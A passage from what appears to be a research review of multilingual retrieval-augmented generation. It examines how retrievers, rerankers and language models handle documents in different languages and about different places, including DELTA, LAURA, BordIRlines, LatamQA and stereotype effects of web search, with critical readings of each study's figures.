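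When passages are equally available in each language, retrievers also show little sign of a general preference for English. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the English version first for only 53% of English questions, the lowest own-language rate among the 12 languages. For Greek and Romanian questions, it ranked the own-language version first at least 97% of the time. When a retriever did not choose the question's language, it usually chose one from the same family or region, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5 often returned passages from the Germanic group, which includes English, for questions in Romance languages. This is consistent with the three languages for which English kept its lead in Park and colleagues' table.

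A preference for the user's language can help with local questions, since a page in Amharic is more likely than one in English to describe life in Ethiopia. E5 strongly favors the user's language, and on MLQA it found the own-language passage more often than BGE-M3 did. The preference does harm when the only good page is in another language. It can also bring up a page that matches the question only in language. On Belebele, BM25's first result was the right passage in the right language half the time, and an irrelevant passage in the right language in another 44% of cases.

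In these tests, choosing a passage in a related language doesn't change the facts, because every version has the same content. Passages in a real collection are not translations of one another, so an Azerbaijani question that retrieves Turkish pages may get an answer about Turkey.

### DELTA: one query in two languages

If retrievers match questions best with documents in the same language, a query that contains both the user's language and English might work better. Park and colleagues built DELTA on this idea. A language model translates the question into English, and GPT-4o-mini supplies likely Wikipedia titles in both languages, alternative names and a short hint about the region. DELTA joins all of these into one long query and needs no changes to the retriever or the corpus.

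The method weights the languages by repeating the question's text. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the question is tied to a culture and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. If it judges that the question is tied to a culture with a confidence of at least 0.85, the original wording appears three times and the English translation once. If the question is not tied to a culture, the original appears once and the translation twice.

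One example is a Korean question about when South Korea last had the Olympics. GPT-4o-mini's confidence was 0.93, so DELTA repeated the Korean wording three times. The search returned a Korean passage on the Games in Seoul in 1988 and Pyeongchang in 2018, and the system correctly answered 2018. A search with only the English translation returned a passage about South Korea's record as a participant, and the system answered 1988.

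The table shows average scores for MKQA questions in seven languages other than English, again based on matching three-character sequences.

| Generator | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

DELTA scores three to four points higher than plain translation on average. But for English questions it lowers the score, because it only makes the query longer. With Qwen3-235B, the drop is over six points.

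Much of the gain over the original question probably comes from changing the question the generator sees, not from better retrieval. When Park and colleagues kept the retrieved documents fixed and changed only the question shown to the generator, adding the English translation raised the score from 63.1 to 71.6, and adding all the other cues raised it to 72.9. The effect on retrieval is less clear. DELTA found a gold passage for 1,235 of 16,828 questions where the English translation had found none, but Park and colleagues don't report how many questions had the reverse result.

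The marking may also inflate the gains. With Qwen3-235B, DELTA scores between 62.4 and 63.3 in all seven languages, while scores for the original questions range from 37.5 to 63.8. Such even scores would be surprising if the system were answering in Thai, Arabic and German. Park and colleagues mention "concise English outputs" when describing their prompts, so the answers may have been in English and marked against English references. That would make the comparison with the original questions unfair, but it would affect the comparison with plain translation less.

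DELTA also offers little to users who don't name their country. GPT-4o-mini infers the place from the English version of the question, so it would probably classify a Korean user's question about the legal drinking age as global, and DELTA would give English more weight. When a question does mention a place, DELTA can lean towards it so heavily that the test marks the answer wrong, as when it answered "Syngman Rhee" to the question about the president during the Korean War.

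### What the reranker does with the candidates

Changing the query can't help if the reranker then discards the right document. *LAMAR* (2026), which presents a language-aware reranker, notes that researchers have studied reranking much less than retrieval and answer writing. The most detailed study, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, April 2026), used MKQA questions in 13 languages and a pool of Wikipedia editions in the same languages. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 candidates, a reranker kept five, and a small language model wrote the answer.

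To estimate how much a better choice of language could help, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 candidates by language and took the reranker's top five within each group. The generator then wrote a separate answer from each group, and they kept the one that best matched the reference. With Llama-3.1-8B and the BGE reranker, the average score was 48.9 for the normal system and 63.6 for the best group. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 46.7 and 61.3.

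Wang and colleagues conclude that the right evidence is often among the candidates and that rerankers fail to select it because of its language. But their ceiling of 63.6 is generous, because it comes from picking the best of up to 13 answers by comparing them with the reference answer. If every group of passages gave the right answer 40% of the time, independently of the others, the best of three answers would be right 78% of the time, even though no language was better than another. Real answers are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but they did not control for it. They could have split the same candidates into random groups and kept the best answer from those. The difference between the two ceilings would show how much the choice of language adds.

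The ceiling is not a strict maximum either, since a mixture of languages might beat every single-language group. Wang and colleagues also report that the best evidence is spread over many languages, but their counting makes an even spread likely because groups that tie for the best answer share the credit equally. A question the model can answer from memory would therefore count as evidence for every language in the candidate set.

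Their other main finding is that the reranker's scores correlate only weakly with answer quality. The correlation between the average score of the top five documents and the answer's score was between 0.13 and 0.20. However, this compares different questions, while a reranker only has to put the documents for one question in the right order. A reranker could do that perfectly and still give generally higher scores to the documents for some questions than for others.

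How strongly the reranker favours English and the question's language is less certain. Wang and colleagues report in their introduction that documents in these languages make up more than 70% of the BGE reranker's top five, but their results section gives around 60% of the "candidate documents". That term would normally mean the 50 documents before reranking. Here it probably means the top five, because the section refers to a chart of the documents selected, and Park and colleagues' counts for a nearly identical search give an average of only 44.5% among the top 50. If so, the two figures contradict each other. On either figure, the share rises during reranking. Some of that rise may be justified, since most of the gold passages are in English.

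Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias with a question about who played the blue lady in the film "The Fifth Element". A German passage naming the right actress, Maïwenn, was ranked tenth, and the system answered "Milla Jovovich" from the top five. Those five were all general passages about the film, each in a different language (Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese). Wang and colleagues say that passages in the question's language displaced the German one, but the example gives no reason to think that language was why the reranker failed to identify the passage with the answer.

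### LAURA: training the reranker on answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, LAURA, trains a reranker to prefer documents that lead to correct answers. They took MKQA questions outside the test set, retrieved 100 documents for each and kept up to five per language, so that no language could dominate. They selected the language groups that led to the best answers, then gave each document in those groups separately to four language models. A document counted as useful if the models' answers contained, on average, at least 80% of the three-character sequences in the reference answer. They then trained the reranker on these examples with the kind of loss used to train embedding models.

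The table shows the results for the BGE reranker with Llama-3.1-8B, next to the estimated ceiling.

| Question language | Before | After LAURA | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 69.8 | 79.3 |
| Portuguese | 66.4 | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| Arabic | 32.7 | 33.2 | 53.6 |
| Japanese | 29.2 | 28.9 | 47.9 |
| Thai | 26.4 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 25.5 | 24.9 | 41.0 |
| Chinese | 21.7 | 22.2 | 33.8 |
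| Average of 13 languages | 48.9 | 49.9 | 63.6 |

The average rose by one point, which closes about 7% of the gap to the ceiling. A second reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, gained 2.1 points. Training the BGE reranker on its own top five documents brought no improvement, so the selection of useful documents seems to matter. Across both rerankers and both generators, the gains were largest in European languages such as Portuguese and Finnish. The changes in Japanese, Chinese and Korean were not statistically significant, and the small gains in Russian and Thai would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 13 languages.

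The low scores in Korean and Chinese are partly due to the scoring method. Correct answers in these languages are typically about six characters long, so they contain only four three-character sequences, and one different character can break three of them. This also makes the training examples less reliable, because a document that led to a correct but differently written answer would count as useless. An irrelevant passage can also count as useful if the model could have answered correctly without it. Wang and colleagues could have screened out such cases by also testing the models on each question without a document.

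### Preferring a language and preferring a place

None of these experiments tests whether a retriever or reranker finds documents about the right place. Park and Lee, Park and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used essentially the same set of about 2,800 translated MKQA questions, few of which depend on place. All three studies also used Wikipedia corpora and the BGE-M3 retriever, so they do not independently confirm one another. The translated passages in MLAIRE allow a fair comparison of languages, but translating a passage about an American football game into Hindi does not change what it is about.

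A method that does well on questions with a single stored answer could do worse on local questions. LAURA, for example, rewards documents that lead to the one answer stored in MKQA. For a German question about the number of seasons of "Man vs. Food", it would count a page with the American number as useful, but not a page with the German number. The same method might learn to prefer local documents if it were trained on answers from people in each country, as in BLEnD, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

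Researchers would need passages that vary language and place independently to tell which one a retriever follows. For a Korean question about school lunches, the candidates could be a Korean passage about Korean lunches, an English passage about American lunches, and a translation of each into the other language. A retriever that follows language would rank the two passages in Korean first, while one that follows place would rank the two passages about Korea first. In ordinary collections, most Korean pages about school lunches describe Korean schools, so a retriever that only matches language can appear to match place. The difference would matter most for questions whose language doesn't identify the country.

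## How the language model uses documents from several languages

Even when a good local document ranks high enough to reach the generator, the generator can base its answer on a different one. Suppose it receives an Amharic page on the Ethiopian Coffee football club and four English pages on football in general. It must still identify which page answers the question. The language of each page, its position and the number of other pages all affect that choice.

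### The same document in nine languages

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, a study first released in September 2025, tried to change a document's language and nothing else. They took 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each came with a few English documents, 3.5 on average, that people had found through Bing. The experiment had four steps:

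1. Google Translate turned every document into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.
2. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short answer to each question from the English documents, with citations.
3. Three other language models and a program that tests whether one text follows from another checked the citations. This left 792 sentences, each with one reliable citation.
4. The model under test read the question, the documents and one of these sentences, followed by an opening bracket, and had to supply the number of the cited document.

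In step 4, the cited document was in English or in one of the eight other languages, while the remaining documents stayed in English. Citation accuracy, Acc, is the share of sentences for which the model's most probable next token was the right number. The gap for a language ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)

A negative gap means the model cited the document less reliably when it was not in English. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for five of the nine languages.

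| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 30.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 |

All six models did best when the cited document was in English. Performance fell by an average of about 8 points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop was largest when the cited document was in the middle of the list, where language models tend to miss information anyway. Each question had so few documents that the middle was usually only one or two of them.

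Much of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of matching text across languages, although Ki and colleagues call all of it a preference for English. In a further test, they put all the documents for a question into the same non-English language, so that there was no English document to prefer. Accuracy was still 9.0 points below the English level, averaged over all models and languages, compared with 13.1 points when the other documents were in English. About two-thirds of the drop therefore remains without competing English documents, presumably because an English sentence is harder to match with, for example, a Swahili text than with an English one. A preference for the competing English documents would account for the other four points or so, or about six for Llama-3.3 70B.

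The sentences may also favour English because o3 wrote them from the English versions and could reuse their names and phrases. Ki and colleagues also ran the test with questions, sentences and source documents in each of the eight languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the rest were in English. So models tend to favour the language of the question, whether or not it is English. But Llama-3.3 70B was about as accurate when the cited document was in English and the rest were in the question's language (87.8%) as when the languages were swapped (87.1%).

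A wrong citation does not prove that the model used the wrong document. To check whether it did, the researchers removed sentences from the documents and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. The cited document had the most influence when it was in English, so a document's language affects how much it influences the answer as well as which document number the model cites.

Another check is less convincing. When the models could choose only among valid document numbers, English still came first, but Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy on English documents fell from 85.9% to 51.0%. Something else must have changed in that run, because removing invalid options shouldn't lower accuracy. A correct number that was the most probable token before would still be the most probable.

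The experiment simplifies real searches because every document was relevant and the foreign-language ones were machine translations of English pages, although translation quality had almost no correlation with accuracy. The method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so it covers only open-weight models, none newer than 2025. As with MLAIRE, the results concern a document's language, not the place it describes.

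### Irrelevant documents in English

Real searches also return irrelevant documents. For each of 231 English questions from a Wikipedia-based set, Ki and colleagues paired a relevant document with one on a related topic that did not answer the question. They then translated one document of each pair. For a question about the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia, the relevant document, translated into Korean, gave the length as 760 km. The model instead cited the irrelevant document, which was in English and described the river's tributaries.

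The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that language has a stronger influence than relevance. Llama-3.3 70B chose the relevant document 97.4% of the time when both documents were in English, and between 92.6% and 96.1% of the time when the relevant one was in another language. Its largest drop amounts to 11 questions. Even the model with the lowest score, Aya 23 with Swahili documents, chose the relevant document 56.7% of the time. Accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language and rose in six, so the preference for English is real but usually small.

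### Documents that disagree

In both experiments, a model might cite the wrong document and still give the same answer. An earlier study by Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), *Not All Languages are Equal*, made the answer depend on which document the model used. They rewrote 197 Wikipedia articles with invented names and 22nd-century dates so that models could not answer from memory. Each article existed in eight languages, and each version gave a different answer to the same question. For example, the English, Chinese and French versions each named a different production company for the same television series.

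The models received all eight versions in random order. For most of the six models, answers from the English version appeared most often, followed by those from French, Spanish and Portuguese. The language of the question also affected the responses. When the question was in Portuguese, GPT-4o's responses contained 48% of the three-character sequences in the Portuguese answer and 36% of those in the English one. The instructions allowed a model to list several answers, so these figures do not measure how often it chose only one.

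Enough non-English documents that agreed with each other could offset the model's preference for English. Wu and colleagues gave several non-English documents the same answer and counted how many it took to match the single English document. It took three for Qwen2-7B and four for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They recommend adding more non-English documents, which assumes that several exist. In a pooled search, the majority is more likely to be English. Wang and colleagues found that rerankers favour English and the question's language, and Park and colleagues argue that most of the marked evidence is in English anyway. One Amharic page among five would then be at a disadvantage both because the model prefers English and because most of the pages are in English.

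The order of the documents also affected the responses. With English questions, the English answer scored highest when its document came first, and moving that document further down shifted the responses towards other languages. A system could therefore put a local document first without extra computation.

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and distinguishes facts that one article lacks from facts on which two articles conflict. The researchers looked for facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but that the English article lacked. They gave each model both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3 and two older commercial models found the fact about equally often in either language. Three small open models found it 12 to 18 percentage points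 more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it.

The researchers then had GPT-5.6 insert a false version of the fact into the English article. The answers mostly followed the article in the question's language, so English speakers tended to get the false version and Korean speakers the true one. Further training on such cases reduced the difference by up to 61.5%.

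These results are encouraging for local documents, because the best models can use a Bengali page to answer an English question when the English page doesn't contain the answer. But the English page may instead give another country's answer. A question about the drinking age may bring up an American page that gives 21 and a Spanish page that gives 18. The pages seem to conflict, but both are correct, and the right choice depends on where the user is. Neither study tested this case. If models treat it as they treat other conflicts, people who ask in their local language would benefit, while Kenyans or Indians who ask in English would more often get the foreign answer.

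### Reading a passage and answering in the user's language

A model may also understand the local document and still fail to give a usable answer. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza tried to separate understanding from answering in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave four small models from 2024 a passage containing the answer, either in the question's language or in another one. When the models only had to choose A, B, C or D, the language of the passage hardly mattered. Aya-Expanse-8B, for example, scored 55.0% in both cases, compared with 46.6% without a passage.

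When the models had to write the answer, they did better with passages in the question's language. Part of the gap came from correct answers written in the wrong language, even though the instructions named the right one. On MKQA, the gap almost disappeared once these answers were counted as correct. Qi and colleagues conclude that writing in the user's language is the main obstacle. A larger gap remained on a test with exact translations of each passage, partly because strict word matching counted synonyms and different spellings of names as wrong.

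Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the document and the question were in different languages, the model scored 48.6 if an answer in any language counted and 15.0 if it had to be in the question's language. Asking the model to quote the answer from the document before translating it raised the second score to 19.6.

The most worrying result in Qi and colleagues' study came from adding three passages that were on topic but did not answer the question, and it has little to do with language. The table shows accuracy on MKQA in percent, counting correct answers in any language.

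| What the model received | Aya | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 41.4 | 34.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| One right passage, in another language | 71.1 | 56.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| The same, plus three useless passages in the question's language | 47.0 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus three useless passages in other languages | 47.7 | 38.9 | 56.1 | 53.8 |

For Aya, the useless passages removed about four-fifths of the benefit of the right one, whatever their language. A single local page retrieved among general ones is in a similar position, which suggests that small models can fail to use it even if they don't prefer English. It also suggests that a system may do better by giving the model fewer passages. Larger models may be less affected by useless passages.

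*XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions. Each required facts from two news articles from the second half of 2024, and came with six related articles that did not help answer it. One question was whether Germany or the United States was first to win a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. A German article reported a German swimmer's win on 27 July, and an English one reported that the first American gold came in the last race of that day.

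When all the articles were in English, GPT-4o answered 62.4% of English questions correctly but 55.5% of the same questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Mistral-large's accuracy fell from 43.3% on English questions to 18.9% on Arabic ones. All five models sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages, which counted as an error.

Replies in the wrong language were rare when half the articles were in the user's language, but accuracy still suffered. Liu and colleagues translated one part of the task at a time into English and measured GPT-4o's average accuracy:

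| Parts in English | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the articles already in English | 57.6 |
| The question | 58.3 |
| The question and the two useful articles | 61.2 |
| Everything | 61.6 |

Most of the gain came from translating the useful articles, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning across languages is the main difficulty. This need not contradict Qi and colleagues, because their questions required finding one fact in one passage, while Liu and colleagues' questions required combining two. However, the changes in score are small for a test with 300 questions per language, and they are not consistent. For example, translating the question lowered the Spanish score from 56.0% to 52.7%.

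Despite these losses, searching in both English and the user's language may be worthwhile. In an initial Amazon study of real questions from users in Germany, Japan and Spain, combining the two sets of results worked better than using either alone.

### Questions with no neutral answer

People in different countries disagree about the right answer to some questions. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces BordIRlines, a test built from 251 disputed territories. Its 720 questions ask which country a territory belongs to and are written in the claimants' languages, 49 in total. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia passages. The researchers varied the languages of the passages and compared the answers.

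Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree. If a model assigns Ceuta to Spain in English and Spanish but to Morocco in Arabic, one pair out of three agrees. Searching only in the question's language lowered GPT-4o's consistency from 79.9% without retrieval to 77.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 78.6% to 71.7%. The same search raised the consistency of Command-R, a model trained for retrieval, from 64.2% to 74.3%, and passages in all the relevant languages raised it to 78.7%. A separate score measures how much the model's choice of claimant depends on the claimant's own language. For Command-R, this score fell from 28.7 without retrieval to 12.2 with passages in the question's language and 5.9 with passages in several languages.

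This dependence reversed when the researchers supplied passages in a language other than the question's, which is good evidence that the passages influenced the answers, though they did not fully determine them. GPT-4o was asked about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea in several languages, with the same neutral English passage each time. It answered "Vietnam" in Vietnamese, citing Vietnam's legal claims, and the People's Republic of China in Chinese, citing Chinese administration of the islands.

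Models also did not cite languages in proportion to the passages they received. For Korean questions, Korean text made up 54.7% of the passages but 28.5% of GPT-4o's citations. For Traditional Chinese questions, the share of text in that language was higher in the citations (44.9%) than in the passages (34.1%). Citation rates varied most among low-resource languages. For English questions, 93.9% of the passages were in English even when the search covered all the relevant languages, so English speakers saw few sources in other languages.

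Li and colleagues suggest that worries about conflicting multilingual documents may be overstated. Their evidence is limited, because the passages come from Wikipedia, which requires a neutral point of view, and only about a fifth of them directly discussed a territory's status. Consistency is also a doubtful goal here. The questions are multiple choice, so a model that always answered that the Spratlys belong to Vietnam would be consistent while favoring one of six claimants.

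### One merged answer or several viewpoints

When the retrieved documents disagree, a system can merge them into a single answer or report each position. The better choice depends on why the documents disagree.

If the documents describe different places, a user whose country is known needs only one answer. For example, someone in Madrid who asks about the drinking age needs only the Spanish figure. If the country is unknown, the answer can list several figures and name the country for each. If one document is wrong or out of date, a single answer is also better, because listing both would make the error seem equally credible.

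Attributing each view to those who hold it is appropriate when a dispute is real. An answer about the Spratlys could say which governments claim the islands and on what grounds, and separately report who controls which islands. Such an answer takes longer to read, and it can mislead if it leaves out how widely other countries accept each claim. Li and colleagues note, for instance, that Ukraine and much of the international community reject Russia's annexation of Crimea.

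The attribution should name the claimant and not just the language of the source, because a document in Chinese may reflect Beijing's position or Taipei's. Identifying the claimant automatically is hard. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label which claimant each passage supported, and its labels often differed from those of human annotators, who also had to judge subtle texts.

Even when a model reasons better about conflicting sources, someone still has to choose the answer format. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) applied a method for arguing through conflicting documents to 60 questions about disputed territories, using GPT-4o. Each question offered two countries as the possible answers, so the model had to pick one no matter how carefully it weighed the sources.

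### Why the reader gets little warning

Models rarely mention that their sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two contradictory statements, usually in different languages, in collections of news articles. The statements might, for example, give different names for the lead singer of an invented band. GPT-5.2 gave just one of the names in 2,385 of 2,400 trials when the collections had about 25,000 words, and in every trial when they had about 1,000.

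The prompt asked for the full name only, which discouraged any comment. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction in a smaller test, models reported more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority. They also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting, so models may do better if they reason for longer.

The language of a statement affected which name the models gave. Most of the 12 models tended to ignore statements in Russian, several favoured Chinese, and the models generally favoured the language of the prompt. The preference for English in the earlier studies is therefore not universal. Readers cannot see any of these preferences in an answer that gives only one name.

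A citation only partly protects users from wrong answers, since an answer can be faithful to a page about the wrong country. If a user in Madrid asks for the drinking age and receives "21" in fluent Spanish, with a working link to an American government page, the user has to notice that the page is about another country, which is harder if they can't read its language. The model's stated confidence is also little help, because models were often wrong on MSQA while reporting more than 90% confidence. Better translation can remove a clue, since a reply in English suggests that the source may be foreign.

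Models are better at pointing out contradictions when they are asked to look for them than when they are not. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to search for them. A system could run such a check before it answers, but it would also have to compare the places that the documents describe.

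## What happened when systems were given cultural knowledge bases or web search

When a collection lacks local documents, a developer can add some or let the system search the web. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025, and later studies tried them with newer models, other languages and images. Some systems scored more than 30 percentage points higher than the same model without retrieval, while others scored lower.

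### A knowledge base against web search

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built their knowledge base from four existing datasets.

| Source | Content | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 239,376 |
| Cube | Names of dishes, landmarks and art forms | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | Practices described on TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes of national groups | 6,871 |

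This collection was a poor fit for the test. Over 40% of its entries come from Cube, which covers eight countries, and only one of them, the United States, is among the ten tested. Cube's entries also contain little information; a typical one reads "Gangan drumming is an art concept in Nigeria".

For each question, the system retrieved the five knowledge base entries whose embeddings were most similar to the question's. In some versions, the language model then discarded entries it classified as irrelevant. For web search, the researchers used a Google service that generates its own query and adds text from the pages it finds. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash could use this service, so they tested GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, with the knowledge base alone.

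The main test used about 34,000 English multiple-choice questions from BLEnD. On those about Ethiopia, including the one about Ethiopian Coffee, Gemini scored 60.3% without retrieval, 62.9% with the best knowledge-base setting and 74.2% with web search. Over all ten countries, the gain from search was much smaller. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues show it only in a chart, but their test statistic sets a limit:

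t = d / (s / √n)

The t-statistic is t = d√n/s, where d is the average gain per question, s is the standard deviation of the gains, and n is the number of questions. The gain is 1 if an answer changes from wrong to right, −1 if it changes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise, so s cannot exceed 1. With t = 6.49 and n = 34,000, the average gain is at most 3.5 percentage points. Search may help most with countries the model knows least about, but Ethiopia is the only country with published figures.

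With the knowledge base in its best setting, the three models answered 80.5% of questions correctly overall, which was not significantly better than without retrieval (p = 0.09).

In a second test, NormAd, models read about 2,600 short stories and judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable in a given country. Web search helped Gemini here too. The knowledge base often returned entries about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, and discarding irrelevant entries only partly solved the problem.

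### Stereotypes in retrieved text

Web search also made Gemini much more likely to endorse stereotypes. The test has about 4,600 questions like the one about "a fighter". Each gives a trait and four nationalities, and the right response is that one cannot tell. Gemini scored highest without retrieval. The reported t statistic of 63.19 implies that search lowered its score by at least 46 points, because a smaller drop could not produce so large a t with this many questions.

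Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that web pages can make a stereotype look like a fact. Search results may also make a model less likely to express uncertainty, whatever the pages contain. The knowledge base did far less harm, even though it includes thousands of stereotypes from SeeGULL, the project behind the test. In one setting, the three models together avoided stereotypes better than they did without retrieval. The stereotype entries take the form "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional", and this label may have made the models less likely to treat the stereotypes as facts.

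Other studies disagree about whether retrieval increases stereotyping. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested retrieval from a collection containing stereotyped documents. On questions whose context did not determine the answer, the nationality bias score rose from 17.75 to 24.09 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 11.82 to 16.98 for Qwen-7B, even though the documents did not cover nationality.

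Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found the opposite when they retrieved general text. Llama 3 8B's nationality score fell from 3.02 to 2.42 with Wikipedia articles and to 2.70 with text from a web crawl. But when the model reasoned step by step, retrieval raised the score from 3.59 to 3.97 with Wikipedia and to 4.81 with the web crawl. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

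These results are compatible if the effect depends on what the search returns. A general passage may steer the model away from a stereotype, whereas a web search for a trait and four nationalities will tend to return pages that link the trait to a nationality. Neither of the two later studies tested live web search, and both used models that are now old.

### Knowing facts and writing like a local

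To test longer answers, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues turned ten of their test questions into requests for stories, such as one about a group of people eating fruit. They set each story in each of the ten countries, giving 100 country-prompt pairs. Gemini wrote stories without retrieval, with the knowledge base and with web search. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4.

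Neither remedy had a significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.83), and there was no sign that the result depended on the country. The researchers calculated that the study had a 99.8% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. They conclude that there are two kinds of cultural awareness. One is knowing facts about a culture, which retrieval can improve. The other, which they call cultural fluency, is writing and speaking like someone with first-hand experience of the culture.

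The distinction is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With web search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, and the raters marked these summaries down. Search may therefore have improved the stories without raising the average score. Leaving the summaries out of the average would have shown whether it did.

Retrieval also had little to add to these requests. In the sample stories about a meal in Mexico, the version without retrieval already mentions *mole poblano*, and the version with search adds *pozole*, *enchiladas verdes* and *pan dulce*. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the first story far more generic, but a Mexican reader may not think that naming more dishes makes a story more Mexican.

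### Web search with newer models

Newer models can gain much more from search. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models access to DuckDuckGo search for questions about everyday knowledge in French. Accuracy rose from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 51% to 63% for the older Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that the newer model may write better search queries. French is well covered online, so the result is weak evidence for how much search would help in less covered languages such as Amharic or Assamese.

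Other gains were small. On *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a set of questions about videos, web search raised GPT-5's score only from 42.2 to 44.8, probably because a text search can't identify what is on the screen. On MSQA, Chen and colleagues measured gains of no more than five points. None of these studies repeated the comparison with a knowledge base or the stereotype test, so it is unclear whether newer models still endorse more stereotypes when they search.

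### LatamQA: a collection that contains every answer

Some of the largest gains were on LatamQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) selected Wikipedia articles about 20 countries. A language model then used each article to write a question and its answer options, such as in which Mexican state the *memela* is a traditional dish. Without retrieval, Mistral-large answered 85.4% of the Spanish-language questions correctly. All the models they tested did better on a similar set about Spain, even though the language was the same.

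*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) compares plain retrieval with knowledge graphs, using 5,848 of these articles. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (memela, traditional dish of, Puebla). The simplest graph method gives the model the triples most similar to the question. A more elaborate method, G-Retriever, selects a connected part of the graph. A trained component then turns that part into an embedding, which the model receives along with the triples.

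All the methods used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, which Poulenard and colleagues chose because it did not already know most of the answers. The last column of the table shows the share of the model's original errors that each method removed:

(accuracy with retrieval − accuracy without) / (100 − accuracy without)

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60.2 | – |
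| Most similar triples | 75.6 | 39 |
| G-Retriever | 89.7 | 74 |
| G-Retriever, graph built with the test in mind | 91.4 | 78 |
| Plain retrieval | 93.4 | 83 |

The paper's summary gives 72% for the standard graph, but the paper's scores work out to 74%, the figure in its conclusion. Plain retrieval did better than either graph because a model loses some information when it turns articles into triples. But using the graph cut the retrieved text for each question to about a third of the length, and G-Retriever beat plain retrieval on questions about food (93.0% against 87.4%).

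Much of G-Retriever's gain depends on training. Its trained component learned from other LatamQA questions, and without it the system scored only 73.1% using the same parts of the graph. The component may have learned how the questions and wrong options are typically written, as well as how to use the graph. Training it without a graph would have separated these two effects.

The close match between the collection and the test probably explains most of the gain from plain retrieval. Every question came from an article in the collection, the search covered only articles in the question's category, and the query included the answer options. Limiting the search to each question's source article raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 96.7%, so finding the right article was rarely the problem.

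On BLEnD, whose answers do not come from Wikipedia, a similar-sized model tested by Lee and colleagues gained at most 2.2 points from the usual set-ups, compared with 33.2 for the model tested on LatamQA. The models, languages and retrievers also differed, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

The graph built with the test in mind fits even more closely, because Poulenard and colleagues took hints for it from the test questions and their answer options. They present it as an upper bound that nobody could deploy, since developers don't know users' questions in advance. But a close match is sometimes realistic. A museum whose visitors ask about its own catalogue could expect gains more like those on LatamQA than those on BLEnD.

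### M4-RAG: model size and language

The benefit of retrieval also depends on the model's existing knowledge. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models on over 80,000 image-based questions in 42 languages. The questions came from CVQA, which covers many cultural topics, and WorldCuisines, which covers food. Each model received five Wikipedia passages per question. The researchers built the passage collection by searching Wikipedia for the correct answers as well as the questions, so it too was partly matched to the test.

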